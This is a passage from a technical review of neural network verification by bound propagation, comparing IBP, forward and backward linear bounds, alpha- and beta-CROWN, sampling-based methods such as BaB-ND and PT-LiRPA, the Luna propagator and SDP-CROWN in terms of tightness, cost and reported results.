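Here e_i is the embedding of word i and c_i its coefficients. For a lower bound, we need the smallest sum possible with at most δ substitutions. Xu and colleagues compute this minimum by dynamic programming, going through the words in order and keeping the smallest sum so far for each number of substitutions used. Each new word either stays or uses one more substitution. The result is the exact minimum of the linear function, and the same procedure works for any network.

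IBP has no such step. It passes a separate interval for each number to the next layer, and these intervals don't record how many words have changed. An earlier method for convolutional networks accounts for the limit on changed words by stretching each single-word change by a factor of δ before the first layer. A Transformer's first layer treats every position separately, so stretching only makes the intervals wider. In this test, IBP therefore has to allow every word to change at once.

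Limiting the attacker to six words does not make D_x small either, because the attacker may choose any six, so every word that has a synonym counts as perturbed. The networks were small, with one layer and 64 numbers per hidden state, and sentences had at most 32 words. But if the embeddings also had 64 numbers, D_x could reach 32 × 64 = 2,048. With two classes to separate, IBP+backward would have been much faster.

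The Transformer, trained in the ordinary way, classified 82.0% of the unaltered sentences correctly. The table shows the share that each method could prove to be correct under substitution:

| Substitutions allowed | IBP | Forward | Forward+backward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 60.6% | 65.0% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 47.1% | 51.2% |
| 3 | 0.6% | 40.5% | 44.5% |
| 4 | 0.6% | 36.8% | 41.3% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 35.6% | 39.2% |
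| 6 | 0.6% | 35.0% | 38.7% |

The backward pass adds about four percentage points in every row. Forward mode's lead over IBP comes partly from the limit on substitutions, which helps most when only one word may change. At six substitutions, forward mode still proves 35.0%, compared with 0.6% for IBP. The comparison leaves out full backward propagation, so we cannot tell how much of the remaining gap to 82.0% a tighter method would close.

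### The LSTM

The same test failed on an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a sentence one word at a time and carries a state from each word to the next. The LSTM classified 84.9% of unaltered sentences correctly. IBP proved 0.6% of the sentences robust, and the forward and forward+backward methods proved none.

Xu and colleagues give no reason, but the network's structure suggests one. At every word, the LSTM multiplies its state by gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 computed from the previous state and the current word. Both factors vary, so the bounding method must relax their products at each word, as well as the curved functions that produce the gates. Each round of relaxation starts from the loosened bounds of the previous one, and a 32-word input requires 32 rounds. In a one-layer Transformer, the number of nonlinear steps doesn't depend on sentence length.

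The final backward pass cannot correct this, because it takes its lines and planes from the forward bounds. If a gate's limits are far too wide, its relaxation carries almost no information. Forward mode also did slightly worse than IBP here, which could happen if the planes around the products fell outside the intervals. The experiment does not show whether full backward bounds for every state would do better.

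The architecture can be verified, since training can make the bounds tight. Xu and colleagues also trained both networks with IBP and with IBP+backward. The last three columns give verified accuracy, except for the no-substitution column, which gives ordinary accuracy.

| Network and training | None | One | Six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, IBP | 78.4% | 76.6% | 76.6% |
| Transformer, IBP+backward | 78.5% | 77.4% | 77.4% |
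| LSTM, IBP | 79.8% | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| LSTM, IBP+backward | 79.4% | 76.6% | 76.6% |

These are averages over five training runs. The backward pass adds 0.8 points on the Transformer, where runs varied by 0.2 to 0.3 points. On the LSTM it adds 0.4 points, well within the variation of about 1.5 points between runs. Verified accuracy does not fall as more words change, because the last epochs used IBP alone, which prepared the networks for changes to every word.

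Another Transformer was trained with the linear bounds throughout, allowing one substitution. Its ordinary accuracy was a little higher, at 79.2%, but its verified accuracy fell from 77.0% with one substitution to 73.9% with six. Certified training lowered the Transformer's ordinary accuracy by about 3.5 points and doubled the share of sentences verified at six substitutions.

### CROWN-LBP on image classifiers

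Lyu and colleagues built the same hybrid for images, called CROWN-LBP, which uses LBP as its forward mode. On the normally trained MNIST classifier, it took 0.032 seconds per image, 0.005 seconds more than LBP alone and about an eighth of CROWN's time.

They prove that, with flat lower lines, CROWN-LBP is at least as tight as LBP and CROWN-IBP, and at most as tight as full CROWN. On the IBP-trained CIFAR-10 network, CROWN-LBP barely improved on CROWN-IBP. Verified error fell from 70.01% to 69.98%, and the average lower bound on the margins rose from 2.1520 to 2.1521. The network's many dead neurons limited the gain, as they had for LBP and CROWN-IBP.

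With the adaptive lower lines, the hidden-layer bounds that take more compute led to a higher verified error, 99.99% for CROWN-LBP against 85.66% for CROWN-IBP. Forward mode's lines had dropped below the intervals, and the errors grew from layer to layer. Both sets of hidden-layer bounds are valid, so a verifier can also run IBP and keep the tighter limit for each neuron, with little extra computation.

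The hybrid gained more on a network with leaky ReLUs of slope 0.01. After IBP training for ε = 2/255 on CIFAR-10, IBP gave a verified error of 52.02% and CROWN-LBP gave 47.26%. An attack succeeded on 44.22% of the images, so CROWN-LBP removed more than half of the gap between the verified error and the attack's success rate. Lyu and colleagues could not measure how much tighter full CROWN would have been on these networks, because it did not fit in their GPU's 12 GB of memory.

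## Backward passes that stop early and hidden-layer bounds estimated by sampling

Full backward propagation spends most of its time bounding the hidden layers, and the hybrids save time by bounding those layers with intervals or forward mode. Relaxed-CROWN-v instead stops every backward pass after v layers, which makes its bounds looser but keeps them valid. BaB-ND, a planner for robots, and PT-LiRPA, a verifier, estimate the ranges of hidden neurons from sampled inputs, so their bounds can be invalid.

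### Going back at most v layers

Lyu and colleagues define Relaxed-CROWN-v as CROWN with a limit on how far any pass may travel. To bound layer k, the pass runs back to layer k − v, where it has a bound A·z + d in terms of that layer's pre-activations z. It then substitutes the linear functions of the input already stored for that layer, P·x + p below z and Q·x + q above it. For an upper bound, with A split by sign as forward mode splits W, this gives

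target ≤ (A⁺Q + A⁻P)·x + A⁺q + A⁻p + d

Layers with k ≤ v have no stopping point, so their backward passes run to the input. With v = 1 the method is forward mode, and with v equal to the depth it is full backward propagation.

The first ReLU step only rescales W_k, so going back v layers takes v − 1 products of n-by-n matrices. The substitution adds one product with a matrix of D_x columns. The whole network takes about r·((v − 1)·n + D_x) multiplications, which reduces to forward mode's D_x·r at v = 1. If the input is as wide as the hidden layers, hidden layer k needs v or k − 1 products, whichever is smaller, for a total of v(L − 2) − v(v − 1)/2 products.

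| v | Products, 10 weight layers | Products, 20 weight layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (forward mode) | 8 | 18 |
| 2 | 15 | 35 |
| 3 | 21 | 51 |
| 4 | 26 | 66 |
| full depth | 36 | 171 |

For a fixed v, the work grows linearly with depth, so the saving is larger on deeper networks. The saving is smaller when few inputs vary. On ACAS Xu, v = 2 takes 576,250 multiplications, nine times as many as forward mode and about 40% as many as full backward mode.

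Memory use also jumps between v = 1 and v = 2, because when v ≥ 2 the pass has to form a matrix between two hidden layers, as full backward propagation does. Increasing v further adds little memory beyond what is needed to store the input functions of the last v layers for later substitutions.

In the example network with the third ReLU layer, whose output w has a true maximum of 1, an intermediate v gives a slightly tighter bound than forward+backward. Forward mode gave w ≤ 2 and full backward mode gave w ≤ 1.5. With v = 2, the pass for z5 still reaches the first layer, so z5 gets the same limit as in full backward mode, 1.5, and its ReLU gets the line with slope 3/7. The pass for w stops at z3 and z4 and inserts their stored functions, each of which relaxes h2 separately. This gives w ≤ (3/7)·4 ≈ 1.71, compared with 1.75 for forward+backward.

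A larger v can loosen a bound because it changes where the backward pass stops. Suppose h is the output of an unstable first-layer ReLU whose pre-activation lies in [−2, 2]. Layer 2 computes h and 3 − h, layer 3 adds them, and layers 4 and 5 copy the sum, so the output is always 3. With v = 2, the pass for layer 5 stops at layer 3, whose stored function is the constant 3. With v = 3, it stops at layer 2, where the stored bounds replace h with its upper line in the first neuron and with zero in the second, so the upper bound becomes 5.

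Lyu and colleagues measured tightness at v = 1 and at full depth, so their results do not show how quickly the bound improves in between on a trained network.

### Stopping at ranges taken from samples

*BaB-ND* (Shen, Yu and colleagues, 2024) plans actions for robots that push objects around obstacles or thread a rope into a slot, using a neural network that predicts how each action changes the scene. To plan 20 actions ahead, it chains 20 copies of this network into one deep network and searches for the actions that minimize an objective summed over the predicted steps. Full CROWN on such a chain is slow, and its bounds become too loose to be useful.

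The planner divides the possible actions into boxes. In each box, it samples action sequences, records the lowest cost it finds, and computes a lower bound on the cost. It discards any box whose lower bound is above the lowest cost found anywhere.

Shen and colleagues change the bounding step in two ways. First, they stop the backward pass from the cost at chosen points in the network, where the planner turns the linear bound into a number as if the neurons there were the input. Second, they sample the box and use the smallest and largest values seen as the ranges of those neurons and of any ReLUs the pass crosses, so no hidden neuron needs its own backward pass. The bounding time is then linear in the number of layers, or constant if the pass always stops a fixed number of layers from the output.

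Relaxed-CROWN-v inserts linear functions at the stopping point, whereas BaB-ND inserts plain numbers and therefore loses the connection between the neurons there, as IBP does. BaB-ND's bound would still be valid with true ranges, but sampled ranges can miss part of the true ones, so the bound may be invalid.

Suppose we draw 1,000 random inputs for the two-output-ReLU example network and stop the backward pass for y at z3 and z4. The largest sampled values will typically be about 0.997 for z3 and 1.91 for z4, while the true limits are 1 and 2. The estimated upper bound on y is their sum, about 2.91, which is invalid because the true maximum is 3.

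BaB-ND's bounds are therefore estimates and are not guaranteed to hold. Shen and colleagues say that planning does not require strictly sound bounds, since it uses them to rank the boxes. If an estimate is wrong, the planner may discard the box with the best plan and settle for a worse one. The plan it returns still has the cost that the model predicts for it.

When Shen and colleagues planned 20 steps with models from about 9,000 to over 500,000 parameters, the time for splitting and bounding rose only slowly, while the time for sampling rose in proportion to model size. They also compared the planner with an exact mixed-integer solver on 36 simpler problems. Within 300 seconds, the solver found an optimal plan for 6, a suboptimal plan for 3, and no plan for the other 27. Because this test compares whole planners, it does not isolate how much time the shortened passes save over CROWN.

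The evidence on bound quality is also indirect. When Shen and colleagues replaced every lower bound with zero, the average plan cost rose from 31.98 to 32.34 on the pushing task and from 31.05 to 33.61 on an object-sorting task, so the estimates help, though modestly on the pushing task. After 20 rounds the planner had discarded 87% of the search space on average. Shen and colleagues call their bounds much tighter than CROWN's, but some of that tightness comes from ranges that are too narrow to give a valid bound.

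### A bound that holds for most inputs

Verification requires any error to be quantified, because a false bound produces a false certificate. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) attaches a probability to the sampled ranges. Its method, PT-LiRPA, runs the backward pass from the output all the way to the input and uses samples only for the hidden-layer bounds.

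The first version of their argument uses a result that the statistician Samuel Wilks published in 1942. Draw n inputs independently and uniformly from the perturbation set, and let u be the largest value of a neuron among them. Now consider the 1 − R share of all inputs on which the neuron is highest. The sample misses this share entirely with probability R^n. Otherwise, at most a share 1 − R of the inputs can exceed u. To reach confidence ψ we need

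n ≥ ln(1 − ψ)/ln R

For ψ = 0.99 and R = 0.999 this gives 4,603 samples, whatever the network or the number of inputs.

Marzari and colleagues apply the formula 1 − R^n to the lower and upper limits together, which is a little too optimistic. With one sample, the two limits coincide and the interval covers almost no other input, yet the formula still gives a positive probability. The two-sided probability is 1 − nR^(n−1) + (n − 1)R^n, which requires about 6,600 samples.

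The bounds for all m neurons must be correct at once, so Marzari and colleagues divide the permitted error among the neurons. As a result, the number of samples per neuron grows slightly faster than m. By their formula, a network with 4,000 neurons needs about 52 million samples per neuron at the same ψ and R.

Even then, the guarantee covers only a share R of the inputs. On the example network, if we know the first layer's ranges exactly and estimate those of z3 and z4 from 1,000 samples, the full backward pass typically gives y ≤ 2.96. This bound is false, but only about six inputs in 100,000 violate it, all of them near the corner (1, 1), where an attacker would look.

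### Estimating the extreme beyond the sample

To cover every input, Marzari and colleagues widen each sampled range using extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest and smallest values in a sample. Let Y1 ≤ Y2 ≤ … be a neuron's sampled values in order. They lower the limit from Y1 by

(Y2 − Y1)/((1 − p)^(−a) − 1)

where p is the permitted probability of error and a describes how quickly values thin out near the minimum. They estimate a from the sample and treat the upper limit in the same way. With m neurons there are 2m limits, so all of them hold with probability at least 1 − 2mp.

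The formula assumes that the sampled values near the minimum follow the limiting distribution 1 − exp(−x^a). Marzari and colleagues say this holds for differentiable networks. For ReLU networks, they propose splitting every ReLU into its two linear pieces and keeping only the samples that fall in the region under study.

The first of three reasons to doubt the stated confidence is that the exponent appears to be wrong. Under the assumed distribution, the true minimum's distance to Y1 divided by its distance to Y2 behaves like U^(1/a), where U is uniform between 0 and 1. This gives (1 − p)^(−1/a) instead of the printed (1 − p)^(−a). For small p, the correct adjustment is about a² times the printed one, so the printed one is too small when a is above 1.

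The second problem is that p must be very small. Marzari and colleagues report average adjustments of 8.3% of the lowest sampled value with 350,000 samples, but they use p = 0.01 per limit, and the joint confidence 1 − 2mp then falls to zero at 50 neurons. A joint confidence of 99% for 2,048 neurons needs a p about 4,000 times smaller, and the adjustment grows roughly as 1/p. Ranges widened that much would probably not stay narrower than CROWN's.

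Finally, random samples of an image rarely bring a neuron near its extreme values. If a first-layer neuron has 784 weights of size 1, an attacker can raise its pre-activation by 784ε by moving every pixel in the right direction. Random pixel changes mostly cancel, so the sampled pre-activations have a standard deviation of about 16ε, and the largest of 350,000 samples is typically about 74ε above the centre. The sample covers less than a tenth of the range and may give little information about the shape of the distribution near its end. Concretization gives the exact range with very little computation for the first layer, but not for deeper layers.

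### Measured tightness and time

Marzari and colleagues use the two-input network on which Xu and colleagues compared forward and backward mode as their worked example. The gain comes mainly from one second-layer neuron, z3. Its true upper limit is 22, but full backward propagation gives 28. The reported coefficients imply a sampled limit of about 21.9, which the adjustment raises to 22.3.

| Method | Lower bound | Upper bound |
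|---|---|---|
| Full backward | −42 | 24.3 |
| Sampled ranges, 10,000 samples | −34.4 | 24.2 |
| Sampled ranges with adjustment | −34.9 | 24.3 |
| Exact | −33.0 | 18.9 |

They also tried sampling the output directly, with the same adjustment and no backward pass. This gave [−34.02, 18.83], whose upper end is slightly below the true maximum of 18.89. The backward pass adds looseness that can make up for small errors in the hidden-layer ranges.

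A larger check used an MNIST network with layers of 1,024 neurons, small enough for an exact solver. The average width of the ten output ranges was 2.28 with the solver, 3.18 with alpha-CROWN (CROWN with optimized lower lines) and 2.66 with alpha-CROWN using hidden-layer ranges estimated by sampling. Sampling removed 58% of the excess width, and all ten ranges still contained the exact ones. The method can therefore give valid bounds even where its probability statement is doubtful, though this check covered only one input at one ε.

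The next table gives the largest ε that each method certified, averaged over ten test images. PROVEN also combines linear bounds with probability. Randomized smoothing certifies a modified classifier that adds random noise to its input.

| Network | CROWN | PROVEN | Randomized smoothing | CROWN with PT-LiRPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 2×1,024, ReLU | 0.0357 | 0.0556 | 0.0461 | 0.0558 |
| MNIST 3×1,024, ReLU | 0.0311 | 0.0352 | 0.0345 | 0.0665 |
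| CIFAR-10 5×2,048, ReLU | 0.0024 | 0.0026 | 0.0078 | 0.0087 |
| CIFAR-10 7×1,024, ReLU | 0.0020 | 0.0021 | 0.0063 | 0.0047 |

On these networks, the ε values are 1.6 to 3.6 times as large as CROWN's. Only the values in the CROWN column are proven, so an ε that is too large would count as an improvement in this comparison.

Marzari and colleagues call the sampling time negligible, reporting an average of 0.004 seconds per call on the 5×2,048 network. That figure is too low for the work involved. Evaluating this network once takes about 19 million multiplications, so 350,000 samples take 6.6 trillion in total, or about 0.3 seconds at the peak speed of the GPU they used. Because GPUs run asynchronously, the timer may have stopped before the work was finished. Total certification time on this network rose from 26 to 82 seconds. Marzari and colleagues attribute such increases to the longer search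 for a larger ε, but 120 calls of 0.3 seconds each would account for more than half of this increase.

Tighter ranges can save time later if a verifier would otherwise have to split the problem into many cases. On 24 robustness problems for a Tiny ImageNet network, the verifier alpha-beta-CROWN took 1,430 seconds and left 6 undecided. With PT-LiRPA, it decided all 24 in 426 seconds. It classified those 6 as safe, but no exact solver confirmed this. The procedure also draws new samples for every case and keeps the same stated confidence, even though each new set of ranges adds another chance of error.

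Sampling can also improve a bound without risking its validity. Marzari and colleagues describe an earlier method that estimates a neuron's range by sampling and gradient descent, then pairs the estimate with a proven range. The lines must hold over the proven range, and the estimate only helps choose among valid lines. This gives tighter lines, but the verifier still has to compute proven hidden-layer bounds.

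## Which hidden-layer bounds branch-and-bound verifiers recompute

If a linear bound is too loose to prove a property, a verifier can use branch and bound, which divides the problem into parts and bounds each separately. The verifier keeps a list of open subproblems and repeatedly takes one, splits it in two and bounds both halves. It returns a half to the list only if the bound fails to prove the property there. The property is proved once the list is empty. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always ends with either a proof or a counterexample.

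*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports an average of 208,018 subproblems per property for one CIFAR-10 network. Bounding the output of a subproblem takes little work, because the verifier handles one margin at a time and the coefficient matrix therefore has a single row. On the network with ten weight layers of width 1,000, that pass takes 9×10^6 multiplications, while recomputing all the hidden-layer bounds, lower and upper, takes 7.2×10^10. A verifier that reuses old hidden-layer bounds can therefore bound about 8,000 subproblems with the work needed to recompute those bounds for one.

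### Splitting on the sign of a neuron

Verifiers for image classifiers usually split on an unstable ReLU neuron, assuming z ≥ 0 in one half and z < 0 in the other. That neuron's ReLU is then linear in each half and needs no relaxation. The split also sets the neuron's l or u to zero without a backward pass.

Suppose we want to prove y ≤ 3.2 on the example network, where full backward propagation gives 3.5 and the true maximum is 3. We split on z2, and in the half with z2 < 0, h2 is zero. With the old bounds on z3 and z4, the backward pass gives y ≤ (7/6)·h1 + 1 ≤ 3.33, which is still above 3.2. If we recompute the second layer's bounds, the upper bound on z3 = h1 − 1 falls from 2 to 1, and z4 = h1 is never negative, so its ReLU becomes stable. These changes lower the bound on y to 3.

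| Subproblem | Old limits on z3 and z4 | New limits |
|---|---|---|
| z2 < 0 | 3.33 | 3 |
| z2 ≥ 0 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| z2 ≥ 0 and z1 ≥ 0 | 3.33 | 3 |

The remaining part, with z2 ≥ 0 and z1 < 0, has a bound of 1.33 even with the old limits. Recomputing the limits therefore finishes the proof after two splits. With the old limits, splitting both first-layer neurons still leaves a bound of 3.33, because the line above g1 is computed as if z3 could reach 2.

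Reusing old bounds works better if we split z3. The half with z3 < 0 has a bound of 2. Splitting the other half on z2 gives a bound of 3 on both sides, without computing any new hidden-layer bounds. Reuse may thus require more splits or a better choice of splits, but each split takes far less work.

A verifier can compromise by recomputing bounds only for the layers after the split. The backward pass for a neuron crosses only earlier layers, so a split in hidden layer k leaves the bounds in layers 1 to k unchanged. The saving is large only for splits near the output. On the ten-layer network, a split in the first hidden layer still requires all 36 large matrix products for one side of the bounds, while a split in layer 5 requires 26, one in layer 8 requires 8, and one in layer 9 requires none.

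### Splitting the input

A verifier can also halve the range of one input, which may narrow the range of every hidden neuron. The old lines are then of little use. On the full box, the backward pass gave y ≤ (2/3)·x1 + (1/2)·x2 + 7/3, which has its maximum of 3.5 at the corner (1, 1). If we split x1 at zero, the half with x1 ≥ 0 still contains that corner, so its bound stays at 3.5. The same happens on any network, because a linear function over a box is largest at a corner, and one half always contains that corner.

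When x1 ≥ 0, recomputing the bounds places z1 and z2 in [−1, 2], lowers the upper bound on z3 from 2 to 5/3, and lowers the bound on y to 3.33. Verifiers that split the input therefore recompute all hidden-layer bounds.

Recomputing hidden-layer bounds is practical on small networks. For ACAS Xu, all the hidden-layer passes together take about 1.3 million multiplications per side. On images, input splitting is limited by the number of inputs, since halving the range of each of 784 pixels just once would produce 2^784 boxes.

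Even more work on the hidden layers can be worthwhile for small networks. For small fully connected MNIST networks, Wang and colleagues used 80% of the time budget to compute some hidden-layer bounds with an exact mixed-integer solver before starting branch and bound, and found that the tighter bounds helped.

### Optimizing the lower lines

CROWN sets the slope a of each lower line by a fixed rule, although any value between 0 and 1 is valid. Alpha-CROWN starts from CROWN's slopes and improves them by gradient steps. Each step computes the output bound and its gradient with respect to the slopes, moves the slopes in the direction that tightens the bound, and clips them to [0, 1]. The bound is valid after every step, so the optimization can stop at any point.

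In the example network, CROWN's adaptive rule set the slope a = 1 for g1 and gave only y ≥ −1. Gradient steps lower a to 0, which tightens the bound to y ≥ 0, the exact minimum.

A linear program keeps both lower lines, 0 and z, and the upper line for every unstable ReLU, and finds the best bound these constraints allow. Wang and colleagues prove that their method with the best slopes gives exactly the same bound if both use the same fixed hidden-layer bounds, l and u. To do better, a method has to change l and u.

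Alpha-CROWN can do this because l and u also come from backward passes, and each of those passes can have its own slopes. Consider a network with a single input x in [−1, 1]:

- h = max(0, x)
- p = x − h and q = −h
- w = max(0, p) + max(0, q)

Neither p nor q is ever positive, so w is always 0. CROWN's rule sets a = 0 for h, which gives p ≤ x ≤ 1 and q ≤ 0. The upper line for p is then 0.5(p + 1), and the linear program gives w ≤ 0.5. Its constraint h ≥ x implies p ≤ 0, but the line is fixed when the program is solved. If the pass for p uses a = 1 instead, it gives p ≤ x − x = 0, so the ReLU on p is stable and w ≤ 0.

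The pass for p gives its tightest bound at a = 1, and the pass for q at a = 0. If both passes share one slope a, then p ≤ 1 − a and q ≤ a, and no value of a brings the bound on w below 0.5.

Separate slopes take up memory. The ten-layer network has 72 million of them if every neuron is unstable:

| Slopes | Growth | Ten-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| a separate set for each hidden neuron we bound | L²n² | 72 million |
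| a set for each layer we bound | L²n | 72,000 |
| one set for the whole network | Ln | 9,000 |

The first two rows count separate slopes for lower and upper bounds. In single precision, 72 million slopes take 0.29 GB. Adam, the usual optimizer, also stores a gradient and two running averages per slope, so the total is about 1.2 GB for one subproblem. Wang and colleagues consider the first option too large to optimize efficiently, so in their method neurons in the same layer share slopes. Fast-and-Complete, an earlier verifier that also ran CROWN on GPUs, used a single set of slopes.

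Time is the larger problem, because changing the hidden-layer slopes also changes l and u, and every hidden-layer pass has to run again. Twenty steps take at least 20 times the work of full backward. If the hidden-layer bounds stay fixed, 20 steps repeat only the output pass, which adds less than 1% to the initial computation on the ten-layer network.

### What alpha-beta-CROWN reuses

The branch-and-bound algorithm that Wang and colleagues describe computes and optimizes the hidden-layer bounds once, before the first split. After each split, it updates only the bounds of the neuron it split. It can also recompute all the bounds in every subproblem, but Wang and colleagues found this "too costly" for the networks they tested. The reused bounds are looser, but the verifier can examine many more subproblems, which worked better overall for most models. Alpha-beta-CROWN, the verifier built on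 this work, won the 2021 neural network verification competition, VNN-COMP.

The documentation of auto_LiRPA, the bounding library behind the verifier, is consistent with this. *Bound Options* lists a setting, on by default, that keeps hidden-layer bounds fixed while the slopes change, so that only the last layer's bounds improve. Sharing slopes within a layer is off by default. The documentation recommends it for very large models, although it makes the bounds slightly looser. A verifier that calls the library can override these defaults.

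Reuse leaves the verifier dependent on the output pass, so that pass should take full account of the splits. Plain CROWN does not. In the half with z2 ≥ 0, it replaces h2 by z2 but still maximizes over the whole box. For z4 = h1 − h2 it gives

z4 ≤ −0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 + 1 ≤ 3

which is worse than the old limit of 2. The maximum lies at (−1, 1), where z2 is −2, so that point does not belong to the subproblem. Beta-CROWN adds a term β·z2 with β ≥ 0. On this half z2 is never negative, so the upper bound stays valid. With β = 1 it becomes

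z4 ≤ 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1 ≤ 2

which is exact. Each split neuron gets its own multiplier β, and gradient steps adjust the multipliers together with the slopes. For fixed multipliers, the pass has the same order of cost as CROWN.

The next table compares verifiers on one of the three CIFAR-10 networks, using 100 properties and a one-hour limit per property. BaBSR and FSB are rules for choosing which neuron to split.

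| Verifier | Average time | Average subproblems | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs, BaBSR | 2,368 s | 1,021 | 36% |
| Fast-and-Complete | 695 s | 119,523 | 17% |
| Beta-CROWN, BaBSR | 226 s | 509,609 | 6% |
| Beta-CROWN, FSB | 118 s | 208,018 | 3% |

The last verifier bounded about 1,800 subproblems per second, while the one based on linear programs needed more than two seconds for each. On a deeper network, beta-CROWN with FSB needed 41 subproblems on average and finished in 5.7 seconds. The comparison does not isolate the effect of reuse because the verifiers also differ in their bounds and hardware. For example, Fast-and-Complete ignored the split constraints in its bounds and had to call a linear-program solver to rule out impossible combinations of splits.

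### Luna: backward passes only for unstable neurons

A verifier can also do less work in each recomputation. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes Luna, a C++ implementation of IBP, CROWN and alpha-CROWN that skips unnecessary hidden-layer passes. Luna first runs IBP through the whole network. Neurons that IBP shows to be stable keep their IBP intervals, and only the unstable neurons get a row in a backward pass.

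The skipped neurons may have loose intervals, but in a ReLU network this does not loosen the bound, because a stable ReLU returns either z or zero regardless of its exact limits. The same shortcut would loosen the bound for a sigmoid, whose bounding lines always depend on l and u.

Luna skips the whole pass for a layer if none of its neurons are unstable, or if the layer is the first linear layer after the input, where IBP over a box is exact. It also skips the pass if every operation before the layer is affine. In that case IBP can be loose when there are several affine layers in a row, although LeCates and Wu describe its intervals as exact. If z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2, then z1 + z2 = 2·x1 lies in [−2, 2] on the example's box, but IBP gives [−4, 4]. The intervals are still valid, and merging the affine layers into one first makes them exact.

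The saving follows from the size of the coefficient matrix. If a share p of each layer's neurons is unstable, the pass for a layer starts with p·n rows instead of n, and each matrix product takes p·n³ multiplications. On the ten-layer network, one side of the hidden-layer bounds takes:

| Share of unstable neurons | Multiplications |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3.6×10^10 |
| 50% | 1.8×10^10 |
| 22% | 8×10^9 |
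| 10% | 3.6×10^9 |
| 1% | 3.6×10^8 |

At 22%, the work equals that of forward mode on this network. The work still grows quadratically with depth if p stays the same. The share also depends on how the network was trained. In Lyu and colleagues' normally trained network, more than 95% of neurons were unstable, so skipping the others would save less than 5%. An IBP-trained network has many dead neurons, so the saving is large.

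The amount of work depends on the share of neurons that IBP cannot prove stable, which can be higher than the share that are actually unstable. IBP's intervals widen with depth, so it may fail to recognize stable neurons in the later layers, where each backward pass is longest. GPUPoly, Müller and colleagues' GPU version of DeepPoly, can also check for stability during the pass. At each earlier layer, it uses that layer's known bounds to turn the current linear bound into a number. If this shows that the neuron is stable, GPUPoly can stop computing its row.

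Suppose the example network had another hidden neuron, g1 + g2 − 4.5. IBP gives it an upper bound of 0.5, so it looks unstable. A backward pass first crosses the second layer's ReLUs and gives the upper bound (2/3)·z3 + (1/2)·z4 − 17/6. Since z3 ≤ 2 and z4 ≤ 2 are already known, this is at most −0.5. The neuron therefore always outputs zero, and the pass can stop before it reaches the first layer.

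### Luna's timings against auto_LiRPA

For alpha-CROWN, Luna uses the more compute-intensive method, keeping separate slopes for each layer where a backward pass starts and recomputing all bounds, including those of hidden layers, at every optimization step. It optimizes the lower and upper output bounds in separate runs. Because each run optimizes only an output bound, it may loosen hidden-layer bounds, so Luna also keeps the tightest bounds found so far for every hidden neuron.

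LeCates and Wu compared Luna with auto_LiRPA on 11 benchmarks from VNN-COMP 2025, using 20 optimization steps for both. The table gives average seconds per problem for six of the benchmarks. The CPU averages cover only problems that both tools finished within 300 seconds.

| Benchmark | Luna, CPU | auto_LiRPA, CPU | Luna, GPU | auto_LiRPA, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 1.41 | 6.19 | 3.94 | 13.06 |
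| safeNLP (sentences) | 0.47 | 5.10 | 2.27 | 8.38 |
| MalBeWare (malware) | 4.26 | 5.30 | 2.80 | 7.70 |
| CORA (images) | 8.37 | 9.53 | 5.25 | 11.93 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 18.63 | 45.03 | 14.45 | 21.22 |
| CIFAR-100 | 44.88 | 136.59 | 13.32 | 25.37 |

Luna was faster on all 11 benchmarks, on both kinds of hardware. Much of the difference is start-up time. On two tiny networks, where the analysis takes almost no time, Luna needed 0.53 seconds and auto_LiRPA about 4.8, because auto_LiRPA has to load Python and PyTorch first. If we subtract these times from the CPU results, auto_LiRPA is faster on five benchmarks, including CORA (4.7 seconds against 7.8) and MalBeWare (0.5 against 3.7). On CIFAR-100, Luna is still three times as fast.

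A branch-and-bound verifier starts once and then bounds thousands of subproblems, so its startup time matters little. LeCates and Wu are still building Luna into such a verifier. They did not time Luna with the skipping turned off, so it is unclear how much of the CIFAR-100 result comes from the smaller coefficient matrices.

The comparison also gives a rough estimate of how much optimizing the hidden-layer bounds tightens the output intervals. LeCates and Wu left each tool's other settings at their defaults, which for auto_LiRPA presumably means fixed hidden-layer bounds. On CPU, Luna's output intervals were 10% narrower than auto_LiRPA's on a benchmark of approximated controllers and about 2% narrower on ACAS Xu. They were the same width on four benchmarks and slightly wider on CORA and CIFAR-100. LeCates and Wu cite their treatment of the hidden layers as a main reason for the differences.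 A gain of this size would rarely justify rerunning every hidden-layer pass in each of 200,000 subproblems.

### A network with 65,000 neurons

A recent measure of cost comes from Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*. They tested perturbation sets that limit the Euclidean distance from the original image, so the set is a ball instead of a box. Their largest network, a CIFAR-10 classifier with six hidden layers, has 65,546 neurons by their count, which includes inputs and outputs. The layer sizes give 62,464 hidden neurons. They ran 200 images on one GPU with 32 GB of memory:

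| Method | Time per image | Images verified |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha-CROWN | 47 s | 2.5% |
| Beta-CROWN | 289 s | 5% |
| GCP-CROWN | 286 s | 6% |
| BICCOS | 282 s | 6% |
| SDP-CROWN | 73 s | 63.5% |

An attack succeeded often enough that no method could verify more than 72.5%. GCP-CROWN and BICCOS add further constraints to beta-CROWN. All three use branch and bound with a 300-second limit, so their times of 282 to 289 seconds are mostly due to searches running out of time. The 47 seconds for alpha-CROWN, which used 300 optimization steps and no branching, is a better measure of how long the bounds themselves take to compute.

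Chiu and colleagues specify the number of steps, the learning rates and the time limit, but not how the compared methods treated the hidden layers. Their general description of bound propagation uses a backward pass for each hidden neuron, while their small worked example uses IBP for simplicity. If every neuron were unstable, separate slopes for each hidden neuron would come to about 2.5 billion numbers, which would take about 40 GB with the optimizer's extra copies, more than the GPU had. The tests must therefore have used shared slopes, kept the hidden-layer bounds fixed or benefited from many stable neurons.

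Better hidden-layer bounds would probably not have made the older methods competitive on these problems. Chiu and colleagues also tested a method that solves a linear program for every hidden neuron. On a convolutional network with about 2,600 hidden neurons, this method verified 24.5% of the images in 0.3 hours each, while alpha-CROWN verified the same 24.5% in 5.8 seconds. On a small MNIST network with 200 hidden neurons, the linear programs raised the verified share from 1.5% to 9%, but SDP-CROWN reached 32.5%.

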